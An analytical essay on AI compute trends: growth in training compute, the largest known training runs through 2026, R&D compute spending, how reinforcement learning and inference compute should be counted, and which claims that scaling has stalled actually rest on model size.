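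Epoch AI finds that the cost of training has grown 3.5x a year, while the performance a dollar buys in AI chips has grown about 1.49x a year since 2023. Multiplying the two gives 5.2x a year, close to the trend in training compute. Higher spending by companies therefore accounts for about three-quarters of the growth in compute on a logarithmic scale.

Training runs can't go on getting longer indefinitely. Suppose a company needs a model by a fixed date and has to decide when to start training. An earlier start gives it more training time, but commits it to older chips and methods. If chips and methods together improve at a continuous rate g, a run of length t achieves a result proportional to

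t · e^(−gt),

which is greatest when t = 1/g. Epoch AI assumes that methods improve 3x a year and hardware 1.35x a year for the same money. Then g = ln 3 + ln 1.35 ≈ 1.40, and the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months.

Epoch AI found that frontier language models' training time had grown 1.4x a year since 2020. At that rate, training time would reach its limit around May 2027, with a 90 percent interval of August 2025 to September 2029. If nothing else changed, growth in training compute would then fall from 5x a year to about 3.6x. Developers could make up the difference by using more chips.

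### Growth in training text

Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters times training tokens (C ≈ 6ND), so it can grow fivefold a year without much growth in model size if developers train on enough additional text. Epoch AI found that language model datasets were growing 3.7x a year. If compute grows 5x a year, active parameters would grow only about 1.35x. This is a rough calculation because the two rates come from different sets of models, but it fits two dense models with disclosed parameter and token counts. Llama 3.1 405B had 2.3 times as many parameters as GPT-3 and trained on 52 times as many tokens, so it used about 120 times as much compute.

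By August 2025, Meta had trained its Llama 4 family on about 30 trillion tokens and Alibaba had trained Qwen3-235B-A22B on 36 trillion. Developers had not yet run out of text. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, contains hundreds of trillions of words before filtering, which removes a good deal of them.

Individual entries in Epoch AI's dataset table are less dependable than the trend. The table seems to mix words and tokens, since it lists 1.5 trillion for Llama 2 7B and 2.0 trillion for Llama 2 70B, although Meta trained both models on the same text. It also lists more than six times as much text for one of OpenAI's two gpt-oss models as for the other, even though OpenAI released them on the same day.

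A larger dataset doesn't always mean more compute either. Qwen3-235B-A22B processed more than twice as much text as Llama 3.1 405B. But it has only 22 billion active parameters, so its training took about 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, an eighth as much as Llama's.

### The largest training runs up to 2025

The table compares five large models. The compute figures come from Epoch AI's list of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, except Grok 4's, which comes from a later Epoch AI summary. GPT-4.5 has two rows because Epoch AI's evidence about it conflicts.

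| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Compared with GPT-4 | Total parameters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 1x | 1.8 trillion (leaked) |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 1.8x | 405 billion (disclosed) |
| GPT-4.5, from benchmark scores | February 2025 | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | 3x | 5–7 trillion (informal guess) |
| GPT-4.5, from chips and time | February 2025 | 1.2–5.6 × 10²⁶ | 6–27x | 5–7 trillion (informal guess) |
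| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | 22x | 2.1 trillion (estimated by Li) |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | about 5 × 10²⁶ | 24x | no reliable figure |

Grok 3 used about 22 times as much training compute as GPT-4, but Li estimates that it had only slightly more parameters. That estimate could be off by a factor of three, but even then, most of the increase in compute would not come from added parameters.

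For GPT-4.5, the higher compute estimate is more believable. Epoch AI says it has better evidence about the chips and the length of the run than about the number of operations. It also expected the model to have cost nearly as much to train as Grok 4, at $490 million. That would be far too much for the lower estimate of 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

The guess about GPT-4.5's size comes from Interconnects' *GPT-4.5*, a newsletter article that assumed five times GPT-4's parameters and twice its data, and so ten times its compute. It estimated 5 trillion to 7 trillion total parameters, with about 600 billion active. The active parameter count doesn't fit well with the tenfold increase in compute, because training 600 billion active parameters on twice GPT-4's leaked 13 trillion tokens would have taken 9.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, only about 4.5 times GPT-4's compute. The article notes that none of its estimates rest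 on figures released by OpenAI.

Grok 4's figure is uncertain too. Epoch AI estimated that training took 246 million H100-hours, based on what it knew about Grok 3 and on xAI's public statements, which were often vague. Performing 5 × 10²⁶ operations in that time would require each chip to average about 565 trillion FLOP/s, or 57 percent of its peak speed with 16-bit numbers. Since large runs usually reach 30 to 50 percent, either xAI did some of the work with 8-bit numbers or the total is somewhat too high.

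From GPT-4 to Grok 4, the largest estimated training run grew by about 3.9x a year, just below the lower end of Epoch AI's interval for the longer trend. This rate depends heavily on xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4. Without them, the leading candidates are GPT-4.5 and Claude Opus 4. Epoch AI's speculative estimate for Claude Opus 4 is 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which implies growth of about 2.4x a year since GPT-4. The estimate for GPT-4.5 is higher and implies anywhere from 2.4x to 5.4x a year. The public evidence therefore can't show whether training compute outside xAI was still growing at its old pace by early 2025.

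### The best models used less compute

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (September 2025) pointed out that most state-of-the-art models from the two and a half years after GPT-4's release had used less than three times its training compute. Growth of 5x a year would have produced a 56-fold increase in that time. Epoch AI's central estimates are 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4o, 3.6 × 10²⁵ for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 3.4 × 10²⁵ for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, all less than twice GPT-4's.

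Both findings can be true because they are about different models. Epoch AI's 5x trend follows the models that took the most compute, and these were not always the most capable. Epoch AI cites Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, which it says exceeded the threefold limit without clearly beating competitors' best models, though its own list puts Behemoth at 5.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, only 2.5 times GPT-4's compute. Grok 4 is a better example. According to Transformer's 2025 news article *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, people didn't judge it markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Lohn, who wrote the 2023 policy brief on scaling, told Transformer that xAI had "tried to brute force their way to a result" while its competitors worked on better algorithms.

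Among the best models alone, training compute nearly leveled off between 2023 and 2025. The change was most obvious at OpenAI. It had used roughly 100 times more training compute for each whole-numbered GPT than for the one before, but GPT-5, released in August 2025, very likely took less than GPT-4.5. OpenAI has not published the training compute for either model, so this comparison relies on outside estimates.

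### Why OpenAI didn't train a larger GPT-5

A model with 100 times GPT-4's compute would have needed about 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, and OpenAI didn't have enough chips. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025, and that even a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would need at least 200,000. With 16-bit numbers and 40 percent utilisation, finishing that smaller run in 90 days would take about 325,000 H100s. That is more than four-fifths of the 386,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch AI later estimated OpenAI had in total at the end of 2024, and OpenAI also needed those chips to serve its users and run experiments.

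The chips would also have had to work together. Transformer reports that xAI's Colossus was probably the only data centre big enough for a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, so other companies would have had to link several sites, which is less efficient.

People who expected a hundredfold increase were also expecting faster growth than the long-term trend. At 5x a year, compute grows a hundredfold in 2.9 years, but GPT-5 came out 2.4 years after GPT-4. A hundredfold increase every two years was unrealistic, You thought, because it would require ten times as much computing capacity each year. One every three years might be feasible.

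OpenAI also had a way to improve its models with less compute. Until 2024, most developers spent about 100 times as much compute on pretraining as on post-training. New methods for training models to reason then made additional post-training unusually effective. Epoch AI estimates that developers could use these methods to reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining compute, though the estimate is based on limited data and the reduction varies between benchmarks.

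This alone doesn't explain why OpenAI didn't apply the new methods to GPT-4.5, or give a smaller model enough post-training to reach GPT-4.5's total compute. Epoch AI argues that OpenAI lacked time. Scaling up post-training takes many experiments and a lot of high-quality data, and the experiments are slower and more expensive on a larger model. Anthropic's models had been beating OpenAI's at coding, and customers had been expecting a model called GPT-5 since as early as November 2023. A smaller model was also cheaper to serve, but Epoch AI was unsure how much this mattered, since OpenAI could have distilled a large model into a small one.

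Epoch AI expected the pause to be temporary because post-training compute was growing so fast that it would soon make up a large part of the total. Tripling it would then cost almost as much as tripling the whole budget. By one estimate, developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, it would grow from 1 percent of pretraining compute to 100 percent in eight months. Epoch AI therefore thought OpenAI's next flagship, which it called GPT-6, would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. It acknowledged that shortages of good pretraining text, or of tasks for reinforcement learning, might prove harder to overcome.

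### Final training runs and R&D compute

GPT-5's final training run may have used less compute than GPT-4.5's, but developing GPT-5 probably took more compute in total. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on R&D compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. Most R&D compute goes to work other than final training runs, such as testing ideas, generating synthetic data and training unreleased models.

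In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated the share of that spending that went to final runs at three companies. For OpenAI, they used Epoch AI's earlier study of the company's 2024 spending. The Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai had disclosed their R&D compute spending when they went public in Hong Kong in January 2026. Denain and Wu estimated the training compute of each company's released models and converted it to dollars using chip speeds, utilisation and rental prices. Because companies pay for training before they release a model, they compared each period's spending with the models released one quarter later.

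| Company | Period | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The shares are rough estimates. MiniMax's depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, which Denain and Wu estimate cost $5 million to $51 million to train. Leaving out MiniMax's video models lowers its share to 12.2 percent, but this is too low because the total still includes research on video. OpenAI's total depends on how many years it spread its research costs over. The company reported $3 billion for training and $1 billion as one year's portion of those research costs. Epoch AI assumed two years, which brings the total to $5 billion. Over four years, the total would be $7 billion and the final runs' share about 7 percent.

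The shares also measure spending rather than operations. Chips sit idle more often during experiments than during a final run, because jobs fail or researchers stop to debug them. A dollar spent on experiments therefore buys fewer operations than a dollar spent on a final run, so final runs probably make up a larger share of operations than of spending.

A company that follows others should need fewer experiments, because it can learn from what has already worked. MiniMax's higher share fits this idea, but Z.ai's is close to OpenAI's, and three companies are too few to establish a pattern.

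Final runs take such a small part of the budget that their size is a poor guide to how much a company is investing in better models. OpenAI could double its R&D compute while making its largest run smaller. It could also cut back on experiments and make its largest run several times bigger without buying any chips.

### What the record shows for 2026

In September 2026, Epoch AI's summary of its research still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run. Companies may have done larger runs, but they had stopped disclosing enough for outsiders to tell. Epoch AI acknowledged in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (May 2026) that it had limited data on closed frontier models released after early 2025.

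OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. There is no published estimate of its training compute, and Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (Max) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* notes that OpenAI has not disclosed the model's size. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, mentions large investments in pretraining and reinforcement learning but doesn't quantify them.

The best clue is the number of chips. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, called it the company's first run on more than 100,000 GPUs, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest*. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, also gave a figure of about 100,000 and identified the hardware as Grace Blackwell. (PC Gamer describes them as 100,000 server racks, but each of those racks holds 72 GPUs, so this must be a mistake.)

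If these were GB200 chips, they had the computing power of about 253,000 H100s. At the same utilisation, they would have matched even Epoch AI's high estimate for GPT-4.5 (100,000 H100s for 165 days) in 65 days. OpenAI probably had that long, since its chief executive, Sam Altman, said on 12 March 2026 that the company was training a new model at its Abilene site in Texas. *GPT 6*, an online log of statements about the model, quotes the remark as a reference to GPT-6. GPT-6 therefore probably used more compute than GPT-4.5, as Epoch AI expected, but no one outside OpenAI can confirm it.

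The run's total compute is harder to estimate because OpenAI has not disclosed the length of the run, the utilisation or the number format. By informal calculation, the chips could have performed about 8 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days with 16-bit numbers at 40 percent utilisation, or 1.4 × 10²⁷ with 8-bit numbers at 35 percent.

If these figures are about right, Astra's training run was larger than Grok 4's, but the record still fell behind the trend of 5x growth a year. If that trend had continued from Grok 4, the largest run would have reached 3.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP by September 2026. Astra's chips would have needed about 210 days to perform that many operations with 8-bit numbers, or more than a year with 16-bit numbers. Another company may have trained a larger model without saying so.

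Other claims of runs near 10²⁷ FLOP are also informal. In 2025, some people suggested that xAI had already completed one, but Transformer called the claim dubious and reported other estimates closer to 10²⁶. You's forecast was that no run would reach 10²⁷ FLOP before 2027. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) asks forecasters whether anyone will train a model with at least 10²⁷ FLOP before June 2027. Astra may already have passed that level, depending on details OpenAI has kept private.

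### Growth in chip capacity

Estimates of computing capacity are more up to date than estimates of individual training runs. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's fleet grew from about 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 to 1.74 million at the end of 2025, a 17-fold increase, or about 4x a year. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025. In May, Epoch AI thought another fourfold increase in capacity was likely.

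Only part of this growth went to research. OpenAI split its compute about evenly between R&D and serving users in 2025, whereas R&D accounted for about three-quarters of its compute spending in 2024. Applying those shares to the year-end fleets suggests that R&D capacity grew about threefold in 2025.

The largest data centres have grown at a similar rate. Epoch AI found that the record for computing capacity at one site had doubled every seven months since August 2024, or about 3.3x a year. Colossus 2, in Memphis, held the record in November 2026 with the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s. If its owner, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), used the entire site for one 90-day run, with 16-bit numbers and 40 percent utilisation, it could perform about 4.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP, nine times the compute used to train Grok 4. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, expected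 Microsoft's Wisconsin site to be capable of more than 225 GPT-4-sized runs a month by the end of 2027, or about 4.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP a month. A shortage of chips in one place is therefore a much better explanation for the pause of 2025 than it would be for a pause in 2027.

World production is growing more slowly than the leading companies' fleets. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024, compared with about 6x in 2023. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. Supply can also jump. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped Google's TPU chips with a combined computing power of 2 million H100s, double the previous quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. That is more than OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025.

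For now, OpenAI and Anthropic can increase their compute faster than the world's supply grows by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI estimated that the two companies used 15 to 20 percent of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025. If they start with 20 percent and quadruple their capacity every year while the world's triples, they will have about 80 percent within five years. Their compute could then grow only about as fast as total supply. To keep their compute quadrupling every year, the industry would have to more than double its investment every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI considers that feasible only if AI starts to speed up economic growth dramatically.

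## How should reinforcement learning and inference compute be counted?

Pretraining took nearly all the training compute of a model like GPT-3 or Llama 3, so the 6ND rule was enough to estimate the total. This changed after September 2024, when OpenAI introduced o1, a model trained to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering. Models of this kind, which became known as reasoning models, also use compute in a further stage of reinforcement learning and in every answer they give. These uses are not included in a count of pretraining tokens.

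### How reasoning training works

A developer starts with a pretrained model and a set of problems whose solutions a program can check, such as maths problems with known answers or coding tasks with automatic tests. The model writes several attempts at each problem, often thousands of tokens long, and a checker scores each one, for instance 1 for right and 0 for wrong. The training program then adjusts the parameters to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely, and the cycle repeats.

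GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning method, compares each attempt's score with the average for the same problem. If the model solves a problem every time or never, all the scores are equal and the model learns nothing from those attempts, even though generating them used compute.

In pretraining the text already exists, but here the model has to write it. Writing a token takes one forward pass, or about 2N operations, where N is the number of active parameters. Updating the model on a token takes 6N, as in pretraining. If the model writes S tokens and the program uses U of them for updates, then

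C_RL ≈ 2NS + 6NU + the checker's compute.

*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) uses the same operation counts per token. It adds an optional 2N for a reference model, an unchanged copy that processes the same text and is used to keep the trained model from drifting too far. A developer that updates on every token therefore uses 8N operations per token, or 10N with a reference model. If it discards three-quarters of the attempts, it uses 14N operations per token kept, without a reference model.

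Microsoft published enough about Phi-4-reasoning, a model with 14 billion parameters, to work through an example. Training took 90 steps, each with 64 problems and eight attempts per problem. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* (2025) assumed 10,000 tokens per attempt, which makes about 460 million tokens. If Microsoft updated on all of them,

8 × 14 × 10⁹ × 4.6 × 10⁸ = 5.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

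Epoch AI estimated 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP because it counted 6N FLOP per token and left out the sampling. Either way, the reinforcement learning stage used less than 0.01 percent as much compute as pretraining.

DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek built on DeepSeek-V3, probably took far more compute. Erdil estimated that it generated about 2 trillion tokens during reinforcement learning. With 37 billion active parameters and 8 FLOP per active parameter per token, that comes to 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP, which matches his published figure of about 6 × 10²³. This is 18 percent of DeepSeek-V3's pretraining compute, and the count of 14.8 trillion pretraining tokens doesn't include any of it.

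Checking an answer takes almost no compute if a program only compares it with a stored one. Some developers instead use a second language model to judge each step of the reasoning. Wilhelm and Kao (2026), in *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, paired a 3-billion-parameter model with a 7-billion-parameter judge. By the 2N rule, judging a token takes more than twice as many operations as writing it. With simple checkers, the runs that earned the highest reward used about 72 percent of their compute for updates. With the judge, that share fell to 44 percent because judging used part of the compute. The experiments covered small models from a single family, so the percentages may not hold for large ones. But two developers could report the same total compute and have used very different amounts of it for learning, and Wilhelm and Kao recommend publishing the breakdown.

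### Why chip time and FLOP diverge

During pretraining, a chip can process all the tokens of a text in parallel, which uses the hardware efficiently, according to the computing magazine ACM Queue. Generating attempts at a problem during reinforcement learning is much less efficient because the model produces them one token at a time.

Suppose the chips reach 40 percent utilisation during updates but only 5 percent during sampling. Sampling then accounts for a quarter of the operations (2N out of 8N) but 73 percent of the chip time. Average utilisation is about 14.5 percent, so anyone who assumed 40 percent throughout would overstate the number of operations almost threefold.

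Nvidia disclosed that reinforcement learning for its Llama-Nemotron Ultra took 140,000 H100-hours. Epoch AI assumed 30 percent utilisation and calculated 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP, but at 14.5 percent the estimate would be about half that. Nvidia also used 8-bit numbers for sampling and 16-bit numbers for updates, so the chips' peak speed differed between the two steps.

DeepSeek's figures show the same difficulty. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a sister model of R1, used 100,000 GPU-hours for reinforcement learning, or 3.75 percent of its pretraining compute. That percentage is 100,000 divided by DeepSeek-V3's 2.664 million pretraining hours, so it is a share of chip time. Even at the speed DeepSeek reached in pretraining, its chips could have performed only about 1.2 × 10²³ operations in 100,000 hours, a fifth of Erdil's estimate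 for R1. The two models were trained separately, but they are similar enough to suggest that his estimate was too high.

### From one percent to more than half

Pretraining once used about 100 times as much compute as post-training, but some developers now report using at least as much for post-training as for pretraining. Toby Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025), reproduces a chart from xAI's launch of Grok 4 that seems to show equal amounts of compute for the two. In *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026), the code-editor company Cursor reports that post-training used more compute than pretraining the base model. For the later Composer 2.5, Cursor attributes 85 percent of the compute to "additional training and RL".

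| Model | Compute relative to pretraining | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.2% (all post-training) | Chip time, disclosed |
| Phi-4-reasoning | under 0.01% | Operations, estimated |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra | about 0.4% | Operations, estimated from chip time |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 3.75% | Chip time, disclosed |
| DeepSeek-R1 | about 18% | Operations, estimated |
| Grok 4 | about 100% | xAI's chart |
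| Composer 1.5 | over 100% | Cursor's claim |
| Composer 2.5 | about 570%, including further pretraining | Cursor's claim |

The figures for Phi-4-reasoning and Llama-Nemotron Ultra are low partly because both models first learned from reasoning text written by other companies' models, and the table doesn't count the compute used to produce that text.

The high figures also need careful interpretation. If Grok 4 had as much pretraining as Grok 3 (4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP) and an equal amount of reinforcement learning, its total would be about 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP, nearly twice Epoch AI's estimate. One possible explanation is that xAI's chart compares chip time rather than FLOP. Cursor built Composer 2.5 on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, so it could exceed a 1:1 ratio of reinforcement learning to pretraining compute with much less reinforcement learning than a company starting from one of the largest pretraining runs.

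The estimate that post-training compute could grow tenfold every four months fits OpenAI's first reasoning models. According to Epoch AI's 2025 analysis, OpenAI trained o3 with ten times as much compute as o1, a figure that almost certainly refers to reasoning training, and released it four months after o1. At that pace, post-training compute starting from 6 × 10²³ FLOP would match the compute of Grok 4's whole training run in about a year.

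Each further tenfold increase in reinforcement learning also adds more to total training compute. In Ord's example, raising reinforcement learning from 1 percent of pretraining compute to 10 percent increases the total by only 9 percent. The same tenfold increase starting from 100 percent multiplies the total by 5.5. In *The scaling sequence discussion thread with Toby Ord*, he guessed that companies had about one more tenfold increase left before reinforcement learning matched pretraining compute, and could perhaps afford another after that.

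Researchers don't yet know the best way to split compute between pretraining and reinforcement learning. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), which used small models, reports that reinforcement learning should take a larger share as the total budget grows. According to *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026), the best share for reinforcement learning first rises and then falls, and pretraining always keeps the largest share. Rush writes in *A technical report on Composer 2* that Cursor got better results from reinforcement learning when it had first reduced the model's pretraining loss.

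### The tenfold saving

Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025) estimates that reasoning methods improve performance about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. The researchers compared o1 with GPT-4o, its likely predecessor, using a fitted curve, as Epoch AI does when it estimates undisclosed training compute from benchmark scores. They estimated that GPT-4o would have needed about nine times as much pretraining compute to match o1 on GPQA Diamond. They thought o1 had probably taken less than 20 percent more training compute than GPT-4o.

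Results for other benchmarks and for Anthropic's Claude models mostly fell between 1x and 100x, so 10x is only a central estimate. The estimate depends on guesses about which ordinary model each reasoning model came from, and it rises when the reasoning model is allowed to write more. About a tenth of the benchmarks that Epoch AI examined showed no improvement, and OpenAI reportedly found little benefit for personal writing. The saving is largest in maths and other subjects where a program can check the answers.

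SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* claims that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pretrained model, GPT-4o. If so, OpenAI improved its best models for 18 months through post-training alone, without adding parameters. But OpenAI hasn't confirmed this, and Epoch AI considers it very possible that o3 was built on GPT-4.1 instead.

### Compute per answer

Brown (2026), an OpenAI researcher, notes in the slides *RL for LLMs* that a ChatGPT query without reasoning cost less than a penny, even as training costs grew rapidly. Reasoning models made it worthwhile to spend more on each answer. A dense model with 400 billion parameters uses 8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP to write a 1,000-token answer, while one with 100 billion uses 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, two and a half times as much, to write 10,000 tokens.

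A developer can also have the model answer many times and keep the best attempt. If each attempt has a 1 percent chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.99^k,

which is 63 percent for a hundred attempts. Attempts by the same model tend to share mistakes, so the real gain is usually smaller. The method also requires a way to recognise the successful attempt.

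Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), in *Trading off compute in training and inference*, measured how far such methods can replace training. For most language tasks, they expected that using 10 to 100 times as much compute per answer would reduce the training compute needed about tenfold. Where answers are easy to check, as with computer programs and formal proofs, they found that a millionfold increase in inference compute could replace a thousandfold increase in training compute. Where answers are hard to check, repeated sampling could reduce training compute at most tenfold, using about 28 times as much inference compute. They warned that combining techniques usually gives less than the sum of their separate benefits.

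These estimates came before reasoning models. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) compared newer models by training compute and by the tokens they used on benchmarks. To score 70 percent on GPQA Diamond, models in the 10²⁵ FLOP group needed 111,300 tokens, while those with a tenth of the training compute needed 1.6 million. The paper gives this gap as 1.4 orders of magnitude, but it is a factor of 14, or about 1.2 orders of magnitude.

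Tokens aren't the same as compute, either. If the models with ten times the training compute had about 3.2 times as many active parameters, as Chinchilla's rule suggests, then the smaller ones used only about 4.5 times as much compute to reach the same score. The trade may therefore be better than he suggests, although he compared averages of the best models in each group rather than matched pairs.

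He also found that in every period he examined, scores stopped rising beyond some number of tokens, and models with more training compute scored higher at any given number. Longer reasoning can therefore make up for only some missing training.

### Why longer reasoning favours smaller models

Longer reasoning strengthens the case for small models. In the earlier calculation, based on the corrected Chinchilla formula, the size that minimized lifetime compute was about 35 billion parameters for a model as good as Chinchilla that processes 10 trillion tokens in service. If longer reasoning raises that total to 100 trillion tokens, the best size falls to about 21 billion. A model that small would need so much training text that the formula is no longer reliable, but the best size clearly falls as the model processes more tokens.

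A smaller model also lets the developer generate more attempts during reinforcement learning with the same compute. It writes faster too, which matters to someone waiting for thousands of tokens of reasoning. Counting only active parameters, Ruiloba Portilla estimates that models have been shrinking by 42 percent a year relative to the Chinchilla-optimal size for their training compute. Overtraining explains much of this, but a developer may also choose a smaller model because it plans to use more compute on reinforcement learning and on each answer.

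Larger models benefit more from some kinds of training and reasoning. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated) describes an experiment where a mixture-of-experts model with 17 billion active parameters needed a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute to match a dense 8-billion-parameter model. Ruiloba Portilla compared OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b with the smaller gpt-oss-20b. The larger model gained about five times as much from each additional token on SciCode, a test of scientific programming, but the smaller one gained more on another benchmark, tau2-bench. So the best model size depends on the task, and hard tasks can still justify a large model.

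### Ord's argument

Ord argues that reasoning models have improved mostly because they use more tokens per answer. He compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the late version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that it was probably built from. When both used the same number of tokens on a competition maths benchmark, the newer model scored only slightly higher. Most of its advantage came from using about 30 times as many tokens. Reasoning training may have added only 1 percent to the training compute of early models like this one, but getting its full benefit multiplied the compute used for each answer by about 30.

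Epoch AI had used the same data and attributed the gain about equally to reasoning training and longer thinking. It credited training with everything Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained with extended thinking off, even though the model was already writing two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor. Ord instead held the number of tokens fixed, which separates the two effects more cleanly, but the older model couldn't have made good use of 30 times as many tokens without the training.

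He then compared how quickly each kind of compute raises scores, using OpenAI's charts for the AIME maths competition.

| Compute increased | Increase | Score | Gain per tenfold increase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inference, o1 | 100x | 20% to 80% | 30 points |
| Reinforcement learning, o1 | 100x | 33% to 66% | 16.5 points |
| Reinforcement learning, o1 and o3 | 10,000x | 26% to 88% | 15.5 points |

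Each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute adds about 15 percentage points, so going from 20 to 80 percent takes 10,000 times as much, compared with 100 times as much inference compute. Comparisons between models fit this pattern. On several benchmarks, o1 needed about three times as many tokens as o3 to reach the same score, which is roughly what you would expect from o3's tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute.

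Ord also used Villalobos and Atkinson's work to estimate that a 1,000-fold increase in inference compute is worth about as much as a 100-fold increase in pretraining compute, the usual step from one GPT generation to the next. Getting the same benefit from reinforcement learning alone would take a millionfold increase in its compute. He thinks companies got their early gains cheaply because they started with very little reinforcement learning, and that further progress from reasoning will depend mainly on longer and more expensive answers.

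Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees that inference often gives better returns than reinforcement learning, but disputes how long the extra cost will last. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to reach 27 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed 5 million, at about a third of the cost. Epoch AI roughly estimates that the cost of reaching a fixed level of ability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. It cautions that benchmarks may overstate the ability of small distilled models, which tend to be more brittle in general use.

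Epoch AI also thinks the evidence on reinforcement learning is thin, since Ord read his slopes from a few points on two charts, and better methods could make the slopes steeper. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* describes progress with an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B).

R₀ is the starting score, A the ceiling, C_mid the compute at which half the gain is reached, and B the steepness. In one comparison, an improved training method had more than twice the slope of ordinary GRPO, though with much less compute than OpenAI used. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested this curve and a simple logarithmic one. Both fitted existing results well, but their predictions were highly reliable only up to twice the compute, and less so for coding and planning. This gives little support for extending a line across a millionfold increase in compute.

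Another objection concerns what counts as inference scaling. Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* asks whether AI agents, which use tools to carry out long tasks, cost more as the tasks they can complete get longer. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* replies that a larger task needs more tokens, just as it needs more hours from a person. If an agent's cost stays at 5 percent of a human's while its tasks grow from one hour of human work to ten, it uses ten times as much compute but is no less competitive. Redwood Research would use the term "inference scaling" only when better performance requires a rising share of the human cost.

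Ord's slopes are reasonable evidence about o1 and o3 on competition maths, but they don't establish how reinforcement learning will scale with new methods or in other subjects. His point about cost is stronger, at least for a new model's hardest tasks, because customers pay for long reasoning every time they use it.

### Growth in total inference

In November 2026, Epoch AI reported that capacity for agentic inference had grown 4.6x in a year, while computing capacity, measured in 8-bit operations, had grown 2.6x. The same computing capacity could therefore handle about 1.8 times as much agentic work as a year earlier. Tracking computing capacity alone would have missed this gain, which was more than a third of the growth in inference capacity on a logarithmic scale.

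Demand seems to be rising faster still. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (May 2026) models how many tokens the world's Nvidia GB200 and GB300 chips could produce if they all ran Kimi K2.6, an open model, on requests ranging from short ones to agentic ones with up to 128,000 tokens of input. Demand for tokens was growing much faster than supply, according to the summary of the findings in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. In October, Epoch AI reported that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices OpenAI charges customers, had recently been doubling about every month.

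If these trends continue, Epoch AI expects compute for agentic work to run short, the best models to become more expensive, and everyday users to switch to smaller, cheaper ones. Many people would then use smaller models even as total inference compute continued to rise.

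## Which claims that scaling has stalled rest on model size?

Someone who says that scaling has stalled may be making any of four claims:

- models have stopped getting larger;
- training compute has stopped growing;
- each increase in compute improves models less than it used to;
- models have stopped improving.

A flat parameter count is direct evidence only that models have stopped getting larger. In the two years after GPT-4, the best models probably shrank, while the compute used in the largest known training run grew more than twentyfold.

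Toby Ord drew a similar distinction in the discussion thread on his scaling series. He thought the scaling laws, which relate a model's loss to its size, data and compute, might well still hold. But he believed that yearly growth in training compute had fallen from more than 10x to less than 3x, and that a tenfold increase in compute had become less valuable in practice, possibly because developers had already used the best text.

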